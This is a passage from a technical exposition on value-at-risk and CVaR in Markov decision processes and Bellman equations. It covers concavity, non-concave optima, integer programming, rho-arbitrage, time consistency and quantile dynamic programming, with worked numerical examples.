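Let Z be the random input, such as tomorrow's demand, and let U be a concave monetary utility. Suppose that for every outcome of Z, the reward is jointly concave in the state and action, and the next state is linear in them. Suppose also that if a₁ is allowed in state s₁ and a₂ in state s₂, then every mixture of a₁ and a₂ is allowed in the same mixture of s₁ and s₂. Then T maps every concave guess f to a concave function.

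To prove this, let X₁ and X₂ be the totals R + βf(S') from taking a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. Let X be the total from taking the mixed action in the mixed state, with weights α and 1 − α.

1. In every outcome, X is at least αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂, because the reward and f are concave and the next state is linear.
2. U is monotone, so U(X) is at least U(αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂).
3. U is concave, so this is at least αU(X₁) + (1 − α)U(X₂).
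4. (Tf) in the mixed state is at least U(X). Choosing a₁ and a₂ well brings U(X₁) and U(X₂) as close as desired to (Tf)(s₁) and (Tf)(s₂), so Tf is concave.

Value iteration from zero therefore produces only concave functions, and their limit V is concave too. Setting s₁ = s₂ in steps 1 to 3 shows that the objective is also concave in the action. Hence, if some action a* is better than a, even a small step from a towards a* improves the objective, so every local best action is a global one.

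Value-at-risk passes steps 1 and 2 but fails at step 3. Mean-volatility passes step 3 but fails at step 2, so its concavity is less useful in a dynamic problem than it looks. Suppose a free ticket has a 15% chance of winning 100 − |a| dollars, where its owner picks a between −100 and 100. The payoff is concave in a whether or not the ticket wins. But the mean-volatility utility with λ = 1 is −0.207 times the prize, so the utility is lowest at a = 0 and highest at a = ±100.

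Bäuerle and Glauner use concavity to derive a simple rule for a firm that wants to keep its cash balance near zero. A positive balance forgoes interest, a negative one costs interest, and each transfer has a cost proportional to its size. For a coherent risk measure such as CVaR, the best rule depends on only two numbers: the firm tops up the balance when it falls below the lower number, draws it down when it exceeds the upper one, and otherwise leaves it alone. The proof requires the value function to stay concave from round to round. It does not cover value-at-risk, and under that measure the balances the firm should leave alone need not form a single interval.

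### Two peaks and a jump

The two bonds of the previous section, each with a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise a gain of $2, give the simplest picture of a false peak. If a trader puts a fraction x of the money in the first bond and the rest in the second, then

VaR_5% = 2 − 102 × min(x, 1 − x).

This is highest at x = 0 and x = 1 and lowest halfway. A local search that starts at 60% in the first bond ends at 100%, and one that starts at 40% ends at zero.

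The best action under value-at-risk also jumps when a bond's gain changes slightly. If the first bond's gain rises to $2.01, the trader should hold only that bond, and if it falls to $1.99, only the other. Under CVaR_5%, the best action is the equal split, and it stays the same when the gain changes by a few cents.

Choosing a local optimum that is not the global one loses only a cent here, but it can lose much more. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (2026) studies a decision maker who can pay to make a loss less likely or smaller, and who minimises this cost plus the value-at-risk of the remaining loss. The possible choices split into two parts, depending on whether the chance of loss is above the tail level p, and each part has its own optimum. One is to lower the chance only as far as p and do nothing about the size of the loss. The other is to leave the chance alone and reduce the size until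 another dollar of reduction costs a dollar.

Suppose a warehouse has an 8% chance of a $100,000 fire, and p = 5%. Sprinklers that lower the chance to 5% cost c. Fire doors that reduce the damage by x thousand dollars cost x²/100 thousand. With sprinklers alone, the fire no longer affects value-at-risk, so the value is −c. With doors alone, the best reduction is $50,000 at a cost of $25,000, and the value is −$75,000. When c is near $75,000, half of each is worse than either alone, because the chance of fire is 6.5%, which is still above p.

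The best plan therefore switches completely at c = $75,000. At $74,000, the firm buys sprinklers and bears the full damage of any fire, for an average total cost of $79,000, while the doors would have cost $29,000 on average, including damage. A firm that searches locally from the wrong starting point may never compare the two plans. In a Bellman equation, these shortfalls add up over the horizon.

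### Which scenarios to ignore

In practice, traders often replace the distribution with a list of scenarios, such as past trading days. With 100 equally likely scenarios, VaR_5% is the sixth-lowest outcome, which is the worst one left after ignoring the five lowest. If the five ignored scenarios are fixed and payoffs are linear in the action, maximising the worst of the other 95 outcomes is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. But there are 75,287,520 ways to choose five scenarios out of 100, and with 1,000 scenarios at the same 5% level, the number of ways to choose the 50 to ignore has 85 digits.

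A mixed-integer program puts all these choices into one problem. Babat, Vera and Zuluaga (2021), in *Computing near-optimal Value-at-Risk portfolios using Integer Programming techniques*, give the standard form, which for 100 scenarios amounts to:

- maximise a number ν over the actions a and the switches y₁, …, y₁₀₀, each of which is 0 or 1;
- for every scenario j, ν is at most X_j(a) + M·y_j, where X_j(a) is the payoff in that scenario;
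- the switches add up to 5.

M is a constant larger than any possible gap between payoffs, so setting y_j to 1 removes the limit that scenario j places on ν. The largest possible ν is then the best VaR_5%. Solvers drop the requirement that the switches y_j be 0 or 1, use the resulting easier problem to bound what a group of choices could achieve, and discard groups whose bound is too low, so they don't have to check every choice.

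Benati and Rizzi (2007) replaced the variance in the classical portfolio problem with value-at-risk and proved that the resulting problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They also gave a mixed-integer formulation and found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if either the number of past observations or the number of assets is fixed.

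Fixing the number of assets makes the search easier. With two assets, the payoff in each scenario is a straight line in the fraction x held in the first asset. The ranking of the scenarios changes only where two lines cross, and 100 lines cross at most 4,950 times. Between crossings, the sixth-lowest payoff follows a single line, so the maximum lies at a crossing or at an end of the range of x. Finding it takes at most 4,952 checks, compared with 75 million candidate sets. The advantage shrinks as assets are added, and with ten assets the same argument gives a bound on the number of checks that grows like the eighteenth power of the number of scenarios.

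The problem is hard in the worst case, but typical cases are easier. Benati and Rizzi solved some instances in a few seconds, while others took much longer, and they report that instances with financial data were usually tractable. Babat and colleagues tested portfolios of 30 to 90 assets on 1,000 to 3,500 daily returns at the 1% level. The direct mixed-integer program did not always finish within an hour on their laptop-class computer. Their method was 1.2 to 46 times as fast, about 14 times on average, and guaranteed a value within 1% of the best.

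The method first finds a good portfolio by allowing only a small set of scenarios to be ignored and enlarging that set step by step. To guarantee that this portfolio is near-optimal, it then swaps the objective and the constraint, maximizing expected return among portfolios whose value-at-risk is better by a small margin δ. If an upper bound on that return is below the required return, no admissible portfolio can beat the first one by more than δ. Older heuristics that solve a series of CVaR problems found portfolios whose value-at-risk was, on average, up to about 7% worse than the best.

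A Bellman equation makes the maximisation harder in two ways. It has to be solved for every state in every round, so 1,000 states and the 149 rounds of the earlier example require 149,000 mixed-integer programs. The payoff in each scenario also includes βf(S'). Because T does not preserve concavity for value-at-risk, f can have several peaks after the first round, and then the problem is neither linear nor concave even when the set of ignored scenarios is fixed.

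### A best action still exists

A best action can exist even when it is hard to find. The Fatou property guarantees one on a compact set of actions when the objective is upper semicontinuous. T does not preserve concavity for value-at-risk, but Bäuerle and Glauner show that it preserves upper semicontinuity if rewards are upper semicontinuous, transitions are continuous and the sets of allowed actions vary regularly with the state. A best action therefore exists in every round of value iteration.

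The contraction guarantees a unique V but not a unique best action. With two identical bonds, holding only the first and holding only the second are both optimal, and a trader who alternates between them still acts optimally. Carassus and Rásonyi (2018), in *Maximization of Non-Concave Utility Functions in Discrete-Time Financial Market Models*, prove that an optimal strategy exists for investors who maximise the expected value of a non-concave utility, and likewise say that it should not be expected to be unique.

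The existence proof needs no cap on positions because it assumes that the disutility of large losses grows faster than the utility of large gains. The example without this condition is a fair coin toss for n dollars, where a gain of n adds n^α to utility and a loss of n subtracts n^β*, with α larger than β*. The average utility, (n^α − n^β*)/2, grows without limit as the stake rises. Value-at-risk has a similar problem, even with bets much less favourable than a fair one.

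### Positions without a limit

Value-at-risk is positively homogeneous, so n copies of a trade X are worth n times as much as one. If one copy has a positive value and the trader may hold any number, then

(T0)(s) ≥ n × VaR_p(X) for every n,

which is infinite. The first round of value iteration already fails, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

Such trades are easy to find in a market with options, because somebody is nearly always willing to pay something for protection against a rare event. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event with a 4% chance, receiving q dollars for each dollar of cover. The VaR_5% of the sale is q, which is positive at any price above zero, even one far below the fair price of 4 cents. The CVaR_5% is q − 0.8, which is positive only if the price is above 80 cents.

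The danger is much smaller for normally distributed returns, because a position then has a positive VaR_5% only if its mean is more than 1.645 times its standard deviation. Without costs or limits, the best position under a positively homogeneous objective is either zero or as large as possible. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has a mean daily excess return of about 0.06 daily standard deviations, so the best daily position is zero.

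Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, study this effect for all positively homogeneous monetary measures, concave or not. They define ρ-arbitrage as the case where no portfolio is efficient, and strong ρ-arbitrage as the case where, for every portfolio, another has both a higher expected return and a lower risk. They prove that ordinary no-arbitrage conditions cannot exclude ρ-arbitrage unless the measure is as conservative as the worst case. If U is less strict than the worst case, some payoff has a utility above its worst outcome. By cash-invariance, subtracting a suitable constant from this payoff makes its worst outcome negative while leaving its utility positive. Because U is positively homogeneous, scaling up the resulting payoff increases its utility without bound, even though it can lose money.

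The classical mean-variance trade-off avoids this because the standard deviation does not include expected gains. Doubling a risky position always doubles its standard deviation, so more return requires more risk. In a monetary measure, expected gains reduce risk, and the total can be negative. The mean-volatility objective E[X] − λσ(X) has the same weakness, since it is also positively homogeneous and is positive whenever the mean exceeds λ standard deviations.

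Concavity therefore does not prevent this failure, though the failure starts at a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. Herdegen and Khan show that CVaR at level p avoids it exactly when some set of pricing probabilities consistent with the market raises the probability of every event by less than a factor of 1/p. With normal returns and a best available ratio of 2.5, CVaR fails at every level above about 1.6%, including the 2.5% used in the Basel rules.

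Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, study a bank that uses a risk measure to limit its traders. In their worst case, a trader shares in the gains and does not care how large a loss becomes. A limit based on a coherent measure fails to restrain this trader exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage, which they define as a payoff that costs nothing or less, has no measured risk and may turn out positive. The trader can add copies of it without ever raising the measured risk. In the Black–Scholes model with a non-zero reward for risk, CVaR limits fail at every level. For options on the S&P 500, the result depended on the probability model, and CVaR limits failed even at very low levels under two fat-tailed models fitted to market data. A value-at-risk limit is weaker than a CVaR limit at the same level, so it also fails in all these cases.

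Armstrong and Brigo attribute the problem to positive homogeneity. A limit on the expected value of a concave utility that penalises large losses more than proportionally works in any finite market without true arbitrage. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) points out that the negative results concern limits applied once, and that the situation is very different for dynamic limits. When value-at-risk is the objective of a Bellman equation, applying it at every step does not help, because selling one-day insurance already has a positive value within a single step.

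A modeller can keep T0 finite with a trading cost that grows faster than the position, or with a cap on the position. If each insurance contract adds $2 to the value-at-risk and n contracts cost 0.01n² dollars to trade, the best number of contracts is 100. With only a cap, the best position under value-at-risk is the largest one allowed. The model of Buehler and colleagues allows both methods through its trading cost, which must be convex and may be infinite for forbidden trades.

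In Bäuerle and Glauner's casino game, a player stakes any part of the current capital in each of N rounds and either doubles the stake or loses it. Under any monetary measure that is positively homogeneous, depends only on the distribution and has the Fatou property, it is optimal to stake either everything or nothing in every round. With VaR_5%, the player stakes everything if the chance of losing a round is 5% or less. At exactly 5%, the value of each starting dollar over ten rounds is 1,024 dollars, although the player ends with nothing about 40% of the time.

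### One shock that moves everything the same way

In one important case the maximisation is as easy as in an ordinary deterministic problem. Suppose a single number Z drives all the uncertainty, and the total R + βV(S') never falls when Z rises. Since a quantile commutes with increasing functions, subject to the condition on jumps given earlier, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = sup over actions a of R(s, a, q) + βV(S'(s, a, q)), where q = VaR_p(Z).

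The shock is frozen at its p-quantile, and no chance remains. The decision maker plans as if q will occur in every period.

Concavity also survives, because the totals X₁ and X₂ in the proof are now increasing functions of the same Z. They are therefore comonotone, so value-at-risk is additive for them and step 3, where the proof stopped, holds with equality. This requires f to increase with the state in every round, which T guarantees if a higher state never lowers the reward or the next state and never shrinks the range of available actions. Step 1 then also works for concave transitions, not only linear ones.

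A house-buying example adapted from Bäuerle and Glauner illustrates the frozen shock. A tenant pays $12,000 a year in rent and is offered one house a year, at a price spread evenly between $200,000 and $300,000. With β = 0.95, a buyer who minimises the average cost accepts any price below about $216,000. Under VaR_5%, the buyer assumes that every future offer will be $295,000, so waiting amounts to renting forever, which costs 12,000/0.05 = $240,000, and the buyer accepts any price below that. Bäuerle and Glauner show in general that a risk measure at least as pessimistic as the average leads buyers to accept earlier.

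The objective can fail to be concave even when there is only one shock. For example, a trader may be able to sell insurance against a large rise in a stock index and against a large fall. The index determines both payoffs, but they respond to it in opposite directions. Each contract loses $100 with probability 4% and otherwise gains $2, so its VaR_5% is $2. Half of each has a VaR_5% of −$49, because one contract or the other loses money 8% of the time.

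Even when the exception applies, the best portfolio may not be diversified. Suppose stock returns are normally distributed with a mean of 7% a year and a standard deviation of 16%, and a safe bond returns 2%. With the shock frozen, stocks earn the p-quantile of their return. An investor who cannot borrow therefore holds only bonds if p is below about 38% and only stocks if p is above it. The objective is concave in the share of stocks, but because it is linear, its maximum lies at an endpoint.

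Bäuerle and Glauner's result on short-sighted decisions, described earlier, follows from the same commutation rule. In a monotone model whose reward does not depend directly on the action, the best action is the one that gives tomorrow's state the highest value-at-risk. An insurer whose reward depends only on its surplus, and whose reinsurance premium comes out of next year's surplus, would choose the same contract whether its horizon is one year or fifty. The one-step objective can still have several peaks. The result does not cover the bookseller's problem, because the cost of an order enters the reward directly.

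### The dynamic quantile model in economics

Economists reached the frozen shock from another direction. In an *Econometrica* article of 2019, de Castro and Galvao built a theory of rational choice over time in which people maximise a quantile at every step instead of an average. Liu and colleagues restate the model in a form that de Castro, Galvao and Nunes generalised in 2025. In that version, these assumptions give a concave problem:

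- The shock is a single number from an interval, and a higher shock today makes higher shocks tomorrow more likely.
- The reward is bounded, rises with the state and the shock, and is concave in the state and action.
- Tomorrow's state depends on today's action and tomorrow's shock. It rises with the shock and is concave in the action.
- The sets of states and actions are convex, and a higher state never removes an option.

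These conditions are close to the textbook ones for an average, except that there must be a single shock and everything must rise with it. These two requirements allow the quantile to pass inside the value function.

The model also has an Euler equation, the condition that a small change in today's choice brings no gain. For a saver with utility function u who spends C today and C' tomorrow, and earns a gross return G on savings, it reads

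VaR_p[βG·u'(C') − u'(C)] = 0,

where u' is the utility of an extra dollar spent. The standard model has an average in place of VaR_p. The proof sets the derivative of the frozen problem to zero, which gives the condition at the single return q. To turn this into a statement about a quantile, the marginal benefit of saving must itself rise strictly with the shock, and the theorem assumes that it does.

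This assumption is somewhat restrictive. If returns are independent over time, and the saver has a power utility and no other income, spending is proportional to wealth. The marginal benefit G·u'(C') is then proportional to G^(1 − 1/ψ), where ψ is the elasticity of substitution between periods, and it rises with the return only if ψ is above one. Liu and colleagues' estimate for the United States is slightly below one, so the assumption would fail in this simple problem. The saver's plan would still be optimal, but it would satisfy the equation with the quantile of the return inside the expression, rather than the quantile of the whole expression.

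Estimating p from such an equation takes at least two choices, such as holdings of two assets, because with one asset, different values of p can fit the same data if the other parameters are adjusted. Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate p and ψ jointly from the two equations. Their method allows explanatory variables to respond to the same shocks as the choices, which a two-step method by de Castro, Galvao and Ota (2026) rules out.

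Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule*, apply the model to monetary policy. Their central bank dislikes inflation away from its target, output away from its potential and abrupt changes in the interest rate, and it maximises a quantile of this objective in a Bellman equation. They derive an interest rate rule for each quantile level, then look for the level whose rule best matches what the Federal Reserve did. Using quarterly data from 1954 to 2025, they find that the Fed mostly behaved as if it had little concern for bad outcomes, but was more cautious in some periods.

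The frozen-shock argument does not automatically cover this application. Inflation and output have separate shocks, and the bank's loss rises as inflation moves away from its target in either direction, so a higher shock can raise or lower the loss depending on the state. A rule derived from the Euler equation may then describe a locally optimal policy instead of the globally optimal one, which makes the estimated quantile level uncertain too.

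## Repeated value-at-risk against value-at-risk of the total

Solving the Bellman equation with value-at-risk gives each state a nested value. Someone who asks for the 5% value-at-risk of a twenty-day plan usually wants the total-return value instead: the highest amount that the plan's whole result will fall below in at most 5% of cases. For rewards R₁ and R₂ on two successive days, the two quantities are

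nested value = VaR_p[R₁ + β VaR_p[R₂ | first day]],

total-return value = VaR_p[R₁ + βR₂].

The course notes *DP for dynamic risk measures* call repeated value-at-risk "dynamic risk" and value-at-risk of the total "static risk". The two can differ greatly, and either can be larger.

### Twenty days with one bond

A bond that loses $100 with probability 4% and otherwise gains $2 has a one-day VaR_5% of 2. A trader holds such a bond on each of 20 days, with independent defaults and no discounting. The last day is worth 2. The trader knows this value the day before, so by cash-invariance the last two days are worth 4. Repeating this step back to the first day gives a nested value of 40 for all 20 days.

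The actual result is 40 minus 102 for each default. The chance of no default is 44.2%, of one 36.8%, of two 14.6%, and of three or more 4.4%. Value-at-risk leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, which is enough to cover three or more defaults but not two or more, which have a 19.0% chance. The total-return value is therefore the result with two defaults, 40 − 204 = −164. The average result is −41.6.

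The nested value is so high because a default with a 4% chance doesn't affect any single day's value-at-risk. Over 20 days, the chance of at least one default is about 56%, so the trader ends up below 40 more often than not.

A nested value does carry a guarantee, but a weak one. In every state, the chance that the reward plus tomorrow's value falls short of today's value is at most p. If no such shortfall happens in T periods, the total is at least the nested value. The chance of no shortfall is at least (1 − p)^T, so

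nested value at level p ≤ total-return value at level 1 − (1 − p)^T.

For 20 periods at 5%, the level on the right is 64%. It approaches 100% as the horizon grows, so in the limit there is no guarantee. If the trader buys a bond every day forever with β = 0.8, the nested value is 10, but with probability one some bond defaults and the discounted total is below 10.

A modeller could instead choose the daily level so that the guarantee holds at 5% over the whole period, which requires about 0.26%. But at that level, the bond's one-day value-at-risk is −100 and the nested value over 20 days is −2,000. The true value-at-risk of the total return is −164.

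### When the nested value is too low

Rare losses make the nested value too high, but ordinary fluctuations make it too low. If each day's result is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of $1, the one-day VaR_5% is −1.645 and the nested value of 20 independent days is −32.9. The total has a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.47, so its VaR_5% is −7.4. The nested value is lower because it adds up a bad result for every day, without letting good days offset bad ones.

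Nested VaR can also leave out a gain that is almost certain to arrive eventually. In the two-state chain from the section on mean-volatility, state B leads to state G, worth 20, with probability 15% in each period, and β is 0.95. The nested VaR_5% of B is 0. If the move to G happens after n periods, the discounted total is 20 × 0.95ⁿ. The chance of still being in B is 5.4% after 18 periods and 4.6% after 19, so the VaR_5% of the discounted total is 20 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 7.5.

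In *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell, Gupta and Shao (2024) collect criticisms of nested measures, including that they are hard to interpret and justify and can be far too conservative. The normal example and the chain support the last criticism. The bond shows that nested value-at-risk can also understate risk, which is a more dangerous fault in a tool for controlling risk.

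### A plan that the trader will not keep

The total-return value also has a problem. Suppose the trader may buy one bond on each of two days and judges plans by the VaR_5% of the combined result. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying only on the first day is worth 2. Buying on both days is worth −98, because the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, which exceeds 5%. So the trader decides to buy once and stop.

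On the second morning, the first day's result is a known sum, so by cash-invariance it does not affect the choice. Another bond adds 2 to the VaR_5%, so the trader buys it whether or not the first bond defaulted. This is time inconsistency as Haskell and colleagues define it, where a measure ranks one prospect as less risky than another and later reverses the ranking on the conditional distributions.

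One remedy is to commit to the original plan. Haskell and colleagues report one argument for this, that people find it easier to state what they want from a final outcome than to specify a risk measure for every period. The other remedy is to use the nested value as the objective. The trader then buys on both days, as planned from the start, but the total-return value is −98.

### Which utilities avoid the conflict

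A time-consistent utility U gives the total return the same value as the nested calculation, so the conflict cannot arise. Let X be revealed today and let Y be independent of X and revealed tomorrow. Y is worth U(Y) whatever happens today, so by cash-invariance the nested value is U(X) + U(Y). A time-consistent U must therefore satisfy U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y) for independent X and Y.

Value-at-risk fails this test on two independent bonds, which it values at 2 each and −98 together. CVaR_5% fails it in the other direction, with −79.6 for each bond and −101.3 for the pair. CVaR is concave, so the lack of concavity is not the cause of the failure.

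For independent rewards, applying entropic utility repeatedly gives the entropic utility of the total, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider monetary utilities that depend only on the distribution and satisfy a condition called relevance. Relevance requires negative utility for any position that loses a fixed amount on some event of positive probability and is otherwise worth nothing. They prove that such a utility is time-consistent exactly when it is entropic utility for some γ, where γ = 0 stands for the average and γ = ∞ for the worst case. Negative values of γ, which describe people who seek risk, are allowed, but the utility is concave only when γ is at least zero.

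The proof builds every payoff out of coin tosses.

1. Toss a fair coin for plus or minus ε dollars, and add the sure payment η that makes the toss worth exactly zero under U.
2. Repeat the toss to get a random walk. Each further toss is worth zero wherever the walk stands, so by time consistency, stopping the walk by any rule with a time limit has a utility equal to its starting point.
3. Choose the γ for which entropic utility asks for the same η. Entropic utility then also values the stopped walk at its starting point.
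4. With small enough steps and a suitable stopping rule, the walk can reproduce the distribution of any bounded payoff as closely as desired. For a payoff of either 0 or 100, for instance, stop when the walk gets near 0 or near 100, and choose the starting point that gives the right odds. The two utilities therefore agree on every bounded payoff.

VaR_5% does not fit into this scheme because no single γ gives both of the following values. It requires the full ε as compensation for a fair coin flip, exactly as the worst case does, but no compensation for a 4% chance of losing $100.

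Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover value-at-risk, which violates relevance because it assigns zero to that 4% chance of a loss. For this case, Kupper and Schachermayer rely on explicit counterexamples, including one from *Time-inconsistency of VaR and time-consistent alternatives* (Cheridito and Stadje, 2009). A concave monetary utility that depends only on the distribution always satisfies relevance, so the theorem rules out CVaR at every level strictly between the worst case and the average.

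Cheridito and Stadje propose two replacements for value-at-risk. One composes one-period VaRs, which gives the nested value, and the other composes one-period CVaRs. They call both time-consistent, but only the second is coherent. Time consistency here is a property of the whole sequence of assessments, which agree with one another because each is computed from the next.

Unlike the value-at-risk of the total, the composed measure depends on when results arrive as well as on the distribution of the total. If the trader learns the results of all 20 bonds on one day, their VaR_5% is −164. If the results arrive one a day, the composed value is 40, although the total has the same distribution. A bank could therefore improve its composed value-at-risk by reporting its results more often.

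### What discounting adds

Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem concerns a payoff that the decision maker assesses at several dates without discounting it again in between. A Bellman equation with β below 1 also moves the discount through U at every step, so the nested value equals the value of the total return only if U is positively homogeneous as well. Entropic utility is positively homogeneous only when γ is zero or infinite, so under Kupper and Schachermayer's conditions only the average and the worst case remain. In the two-state chain, entropic utility with γ = 0.1 gives B a nested value of 13.8 and a total-return value of about 14.1.

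Benyamine and colleagues arrive at nearly the same list from a different problem. Their risk measure applies to uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The decision maker averages over outcomes for each possible set of probabilities, then assesses the spread of these averages. In the bond and chain examples, the model is known and the risk lies in the outcomes, so their theorem does not directly apply.

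They ask which risk measures satisfy a Bellman equation in every model of this kind, provided that the uncertainty about different states is independent and the possible models form a convex set. Among monotone measures that depend only on the distribution, only the average, the worst case and the best case qualify if the unknown probabilities are drawn afresh in each period. If they are drawn once and for all, the average no longer qualifies.

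In the second case, the average does not satisfy the Bellman equation because a machine's survival gives information about its survival probability. Suppose a machine earns $1 a day while it runs, including the day it breaks down, and β is 1/2. Each day it survives with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If X is fixed, the machine's average worth is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386. Putting that number into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives only 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 ≈ 1.347. A machine that has survived its first day probably has a high X, but the equation still uses the average survival rate of ½.

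The proof first shows that a measure that satisfies a Bellman equation must value a sure sum at face value, be positively homogeneous and be additive for independent outcomes. Homogeneity excludes entropic utility, and additivity excludes CVaR. A representation theorem from 2024 then shows that any monotone measure with these properties is a weighted mixture of entropic utilities. Because of homogeneity, the mixture can put weight only on the best case, the average and the worst case, and an argument using independent uniform variables shows that all the weight must be on one of them.

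Value-at-risk fails whether the probabilities are fixed or redrawn, and Benyamine and colleagues list finding the best policy as NP-hard in both settings. They also note that, for value-at-risk as for other measures, the modeller can either accept a nested value as the objective or keep the total-return value and enlarge the state.

### Carrying the remaining risk level

*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) adds the risk level p to the state. Here p is the total probability allowed for bad outcomes, which the decision maker divides among the possible next states. Allowing more in one next state leaves less for the others, so the level changes as events unfold.

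The step that makes this work uses floors, in the sense of the earlier proofs. Suppose that the next state is s₁, s₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … A number z is a floor for the total X at level p if P(X < z) is at most p. That probability is the average of the conditional probabilities P(X < z | sᵢ). So z is a floor exactly when there are levels qᵢ such that z is a floor at level qᵢ in each state sᵢ and the average of the levels, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, is at most p. The highest number that is a floor in every state is the lowest of the separate values-at-risk, which gives

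VaR_p(X) = max over levels q of min over states i of VaR_{qᵢ}(X | sᵢ), where Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p.

A state with qᵢ = 1 drops out of the minimum because the budget covers every outcome there. For dynamic programming, let v(s, p) be the best value-at-risk at level p from state s onwards. The right-hand side then depends only on the next-period values v(sᵢ, qᵢ) at the different levels qᵢ and the reward along the way.

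In the two-day bond problem, buying a bond with one day left is worth 2 if the remaining level is at least 4% and −100 otherwise, in which case the trader should buy nothing and get 0. On the first day, the trader buys a bond with a budget of 5%. Covering the branch in which it defaults uses 4%, which leaves 1% for the branch in which it pays. That branch has a probability of 96%, so the level there is 1%/0.96, or about 1.04%. This is below 4%, so the trader buys no second bond. The value is 2, the same as in the original plan.

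Carrying the remaining level forward removes the time inconsistency. The trader bought a second bond by starting again with a fresh 5%, although the first bond had already used up most of the budget. The ordinary Bellman equation likewise resets the level to 5% in every period, so its value for state B in the two-state chain never rises above 0. When the level is carried forward instead, it rises to 5.9% after one period without a move, 6.9% after two, and 93% after 18. At that point the budget covers one more failure to move, and the total-return value is 7.5.

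Li and colleagues explain that good results so far lower the level and make the decision maker more cautious, while bad results raise it and make bolder actions attractive. They conclude that the usual notion of time consistency does not fit a quantile objective, because the objective is a family of measures, one for each level. They prove a weaker version for this family. Roughly, if one process has at least as high a quantile as another at every level, whatever the starting information, it also has at least as high a quantile today.

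The maximisation over levels is straightforward when there are finitely many states and outcomes, because v(s, p) is then a step function of p. The algorithm starts with every qᵢ at zero and repeatedly raises the level of whichever next state currently has the lowest value, until the probability-weighted average of the levels reaches p. Continuing to 100% gives the answer for every p in a single pass. The recursion needs all these levels, because today's value at 5% may depend on tomorrow's value at 1% or 93%.

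The amount of computation depends on how many steps the functions have. If rewards are integers between −R and R and there are T periods, the total can take at most 2RT + 1 values, which is 4,001 for R = 100 and T = 20. With arbitrary rewards, the number of steps can grow exponentially with T. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing the functions at a fixed grid of levels, for example 10,000.

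With an infinite horizon and a discount factor β below 1, value iteration on v(s, p) converges at the rate β. The earlier contraction proof applies because the max-min step is also monotone and cash-invariant. Raising tomorrow's values never lowers its result, and adding a known sum to all of them raises the result by that sum. A modeller who wants the value-at-risk of the total return therefore keeps the convergence guarantee but needs a larger state.

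### Exact for value-at-risk, wrong for CVaR

Hau and colleagues supplied the short proof with floors and corrected a detail in the budget constraint. Li and colleagues define their objective as the lower quantile, which requires the strict constraint Σ pᵢqᵢ < p. For example, a fair coin that pays $1 or nothing has a lower median of 0. If the constraint allows equality, a budget of 50% covers the losing side completely, and the formula gives 1, the upper median. Allowing equality is correct for the upper quantile, which is value-at-risk as defined here.

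Their larger finding concerns CVaR. A similar formula, due to Pflug and Pichler (2016), splits CVaR over next states:

CVaR_p(X) = min over weights w of Σ wᵢ CVaR_{pwᵢ/pᵢ}(X | sᵢ),

where the weights add up to 1 and pwᵢ is at most pᵢ. The formula is correct for a fixed policy. From 2015 on, a series of papers also used it to find the best policy, by choosing the best action inside the sum for each state and each level. Hau and colleagues show that this can give a wrong answer, however finely a computer divides the levels.

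In the counterexample, CVaR is the average of the worst p = 50% of outcomes, and a firm reaches one of two branches with equal probability. In branch 1 it can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it and lose 50 with probability 40% or gain 100 with probability 60%. In branch 2 it gets 10. If the firm declines the gamble, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it accepts, the worst half is a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, which average −14. The firm should therefore decline, which gives the best CVaR of 0.

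The formula gives the following values for different weights on branch 1.

| Weight on branch 1 | Gamble | Decline | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all weights | −14 | 0 | 4 |

For each fixed action, the lowest value over all weights is the true CVaR, which is −14 for the gamble and 0 for declining. The dynamic program instead finds the better action for each weight and then takes the lowest of these values, which is 4. No policy achieves this value, because the firm has to choose its action before the worst case is settled. Declining has its lowest value at weight 1, but at that weight the program switches to the gamble. At the weight that gives 4, the two actions tie, so the program could even recommend the gamble, with its true CVaR of −14.

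A maximum of minimums is never above the corresponding minimum of maximums, and can be smaller. CVaR is a minimum over weights, so exchanging it with the maximum over policies can change the result. Value-at-risk is a maximum over levels, and the order of two maximums never matters. The remaining minimum, over next states, can also be exchanged with the maximum over policies, because each state has its own action and improving one state's value never lowers another's.

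CVaR is concave, which makes it easier than value-at-risk to optimise in a single decision and also gives its representation as a minimum. In a problem with several steps, that representation breaks the decomposition by risk level, but the decomposition is exact for value-at-risk, which is not concave.

The failure is limited to dynamic programs that track the risk level, and programs that track the accumulated reward instead still find the best CVaR policy. Hau and colleagues show that a published decomposition of the entropic value-at-risk, a more conservative risk measure related to CVaR, fails even for a fixed policy.

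### Searching for a target

Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, avoid levels by fixing an amount and minimizing the chance of missing it. An outer search then adjusts the amount to find the highest one that a plan will miss with a chance of at most 5%.

The standard Bellman equation for expected values solves the inner problem, because the probability of missing the target is the expected value of a variable that is 1 when the plan misses it and 0 otherwise. The state needs one extra variable, the remaining goal, which is the target minus the rewards collected so far.

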